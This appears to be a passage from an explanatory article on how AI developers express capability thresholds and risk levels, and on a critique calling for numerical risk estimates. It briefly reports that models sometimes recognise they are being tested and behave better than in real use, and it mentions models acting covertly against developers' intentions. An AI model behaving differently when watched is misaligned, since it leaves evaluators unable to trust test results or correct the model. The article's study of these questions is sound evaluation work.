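Moving from "cannot rule out" to near certainty raises the risk by less than a factor of five in each row, but the risk differs by a factor of 1,000 between the top and bottom rows. A developer that reports only its confidence about the capability therefore leaves out most of what someone needs to judge the risk.

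By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped trying to settle some questions about capability. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it admits this is difficult to establish "with full confidence". It explains that once the right safeguards are in place, it matters less exactly whether a model has crossed the capability threshold.

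More evidence wouldn't change the decision to add safeguards, but the remaining risk still depends on the model's ability. Suppose the safeguards stop 99 of 100 people who seek help with a weapon. The one who gets through is more dangerous if the model is far past the threshold than if it is just short of it. Anthropic judged the remaining risk for Opus 5 to be "low but still not negligible".

### When tests no longer rule anything out

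Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests for another danger, AI that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. A model that failed them almost certainly couldn't do this, but passing was inconclusive. Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, so the tests no longer show that it is safely below the danger level.

Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 hadn't crossed the threshold. It relied mainly on its staff's experience that the model wasn't close to replacing them, and on internal measurements showing that AI had not doubled the overall pace of the company's progress. These measurements are a reasonable way to detect a dramatic acceleration, but only once it has begun.

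Different measures can also give conflicting results. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, discusses a model that Anthropic planned to use only internally. On a general index of ability, the model was about one month's progress ahead of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. The commentary describes a much bigger jump on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers.

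Anthropic reached its conclusion about novel biological weapons by comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well on automated tests, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic had seen Opus 5 waste hours checking its own work, and cited a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one of its two runs and none in the other.

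If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself, and Anthropic acknowledges not having repeated it at scale. The company also ran no expert tests or trials with human participants in this area, because it had judged Opus 5 to be no more capable than Mythos 5.

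In an argument by comparison, any doubt about the older model carries over to the newer one. If an assessor is 90% sure that Mythos 5 is below the threshold and 90% sure that Opus 5 is no more capable, she can guarantee only 80% confidence that Opus 5 is below it. Under the rule Anthropic described in 2025, she would also have to show that Opus 5 was "sufficiently far" below the threshold. Anthropic concluded only that Opus 5 "does not cross" it.

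### What "very low" leaves open

Anthropic also rates the risk that a model will cause serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called this risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the risk at "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic also rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low", though higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

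So the estimate rose while the label stayed the same. Anthropic deserves credit for pointing this out, since a reader who saw only the label would have missed it. But without numbers, nobody can tell how much the risk rose or how much further it could rise before the label changed. If "very low" meant anything up to 1%, like the lowest category on the IPCC's likelihood scale, the risk could rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 under the same label.

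Anthropic discusses its confidence separately from its estimate. It found that Opus 5's ability to act covertly gave no reason to be less confident than it had been about earlier models. According to the company, then, neither the estimate nor the confidence changed between Mythos Preview and Opus 5. Readers still can't tell from this how confident the company is, and the average risk could depend mostly on the chance that the assessment is wrong.

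Test results are open to doubt partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Anthropic saw raised levels of this awareness in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. It tried to make its tests more realistic by using its own code and records of real work, and thought the problem was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

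*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the assessment of an earlier model, argues that some behavioural tests may not measure what they are supposed to, and that the AI models that grade the results are very similar to the one under test. It says that Anthropic's reassurance "outruns the evidence" in places, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. This criticism concerns the standard of proof, so someone could accept it and still agree that the risk is probably very low.

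The critique also notes that Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 4.8 partly on its assessment of Mythos Preview. The verdict on Opus 5 is also partly based on that assessment. If the assessment is mistaken, all of these verdicts may be wrong.

### The missing level of acceptable risk

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) makes a broader complaint. Its three writers were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster if anyone builds it soon. They reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or had a plan for estimating that risk in numbers.

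They also asked what Google DeepMind meant by "cannot rule out". They wrote that if the company meant a particular level of confidence and not "literally zero chance", it could easily say so.

Much of their criticism concerns tests that miss a danger. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 30%, and her tests would detect it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 8% (0.06/0.76). That is still too high to rule out the capability if the cutoff is 5%. To meet that cutoff, the tests would need to detect the capability about 88% of the time. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish how often their tests miss a dangerous capability and how often they raise a false alarm.

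They would also have companies estimate the total risk, including from dangers that nobody has thought of. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it is small, though a company could reasonably leave one out if it had shown that the risk was below some figure.

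Later documents address part of this critique. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports that cover all its current models and safeguards together. These reports are closer than a list of separate thresholds to the overall assessment that Collman and colleagues wanted. OpenAI's figures on how often Astra refuses forbidden requests give some idea of how well one safeguard works, and the company separately considers misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model.

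Developers still mostly describe the level of acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic aimed to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", while OpenAI wanted to "sufficiently" minimise them. Google DeepMind came closer to defining a risk. One of its thresholds for weapons concerns how much a model adds to expected harm "at severe scale", which accounts for both the likelihood and the severity of an attack. But this threshold determines when the company should consider safeguards, not how much risk may remain once they are in place.

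### Would the numbers mean anything?

Developers can reply that any figures would be guesses. Microsoft, for example, defends thresholds written in words, saying that they are flexible and that researchers are still learning how to assess these risks.

Collman and colleagues accept that the figures would often be guesses and that critics would dispute them. They see this as much of the reason to publish the figures, since people can't challenge an estimate they haven't seen. They add that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a very different response from a 0.2% chance.

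The objection that figures are guesses is weaker against a cutoff for "cannot rule out". The cutoff is a choice, like a risk limit, and a company can apply it without a precise estimate. If the cutoff is 5% and the company's assessors put the chance of a dangerous capability between 10% and 40%, they don't need to agree on a figure to know that the company should act. They need more precision only when their range includes the cutoff, and then the company can collect more evidence or add the safeguards anyway.

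A company may still have a commercial reason to avoid numbers. A company that announced it would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe could look more reckless than a competitor that called the same risk "very low". Collman and colleagues think pressures like this help explain why companies don't publish estimates. They suggest that companies could at least share them privately with auditors and regulators who have the power to stop dangerous work.
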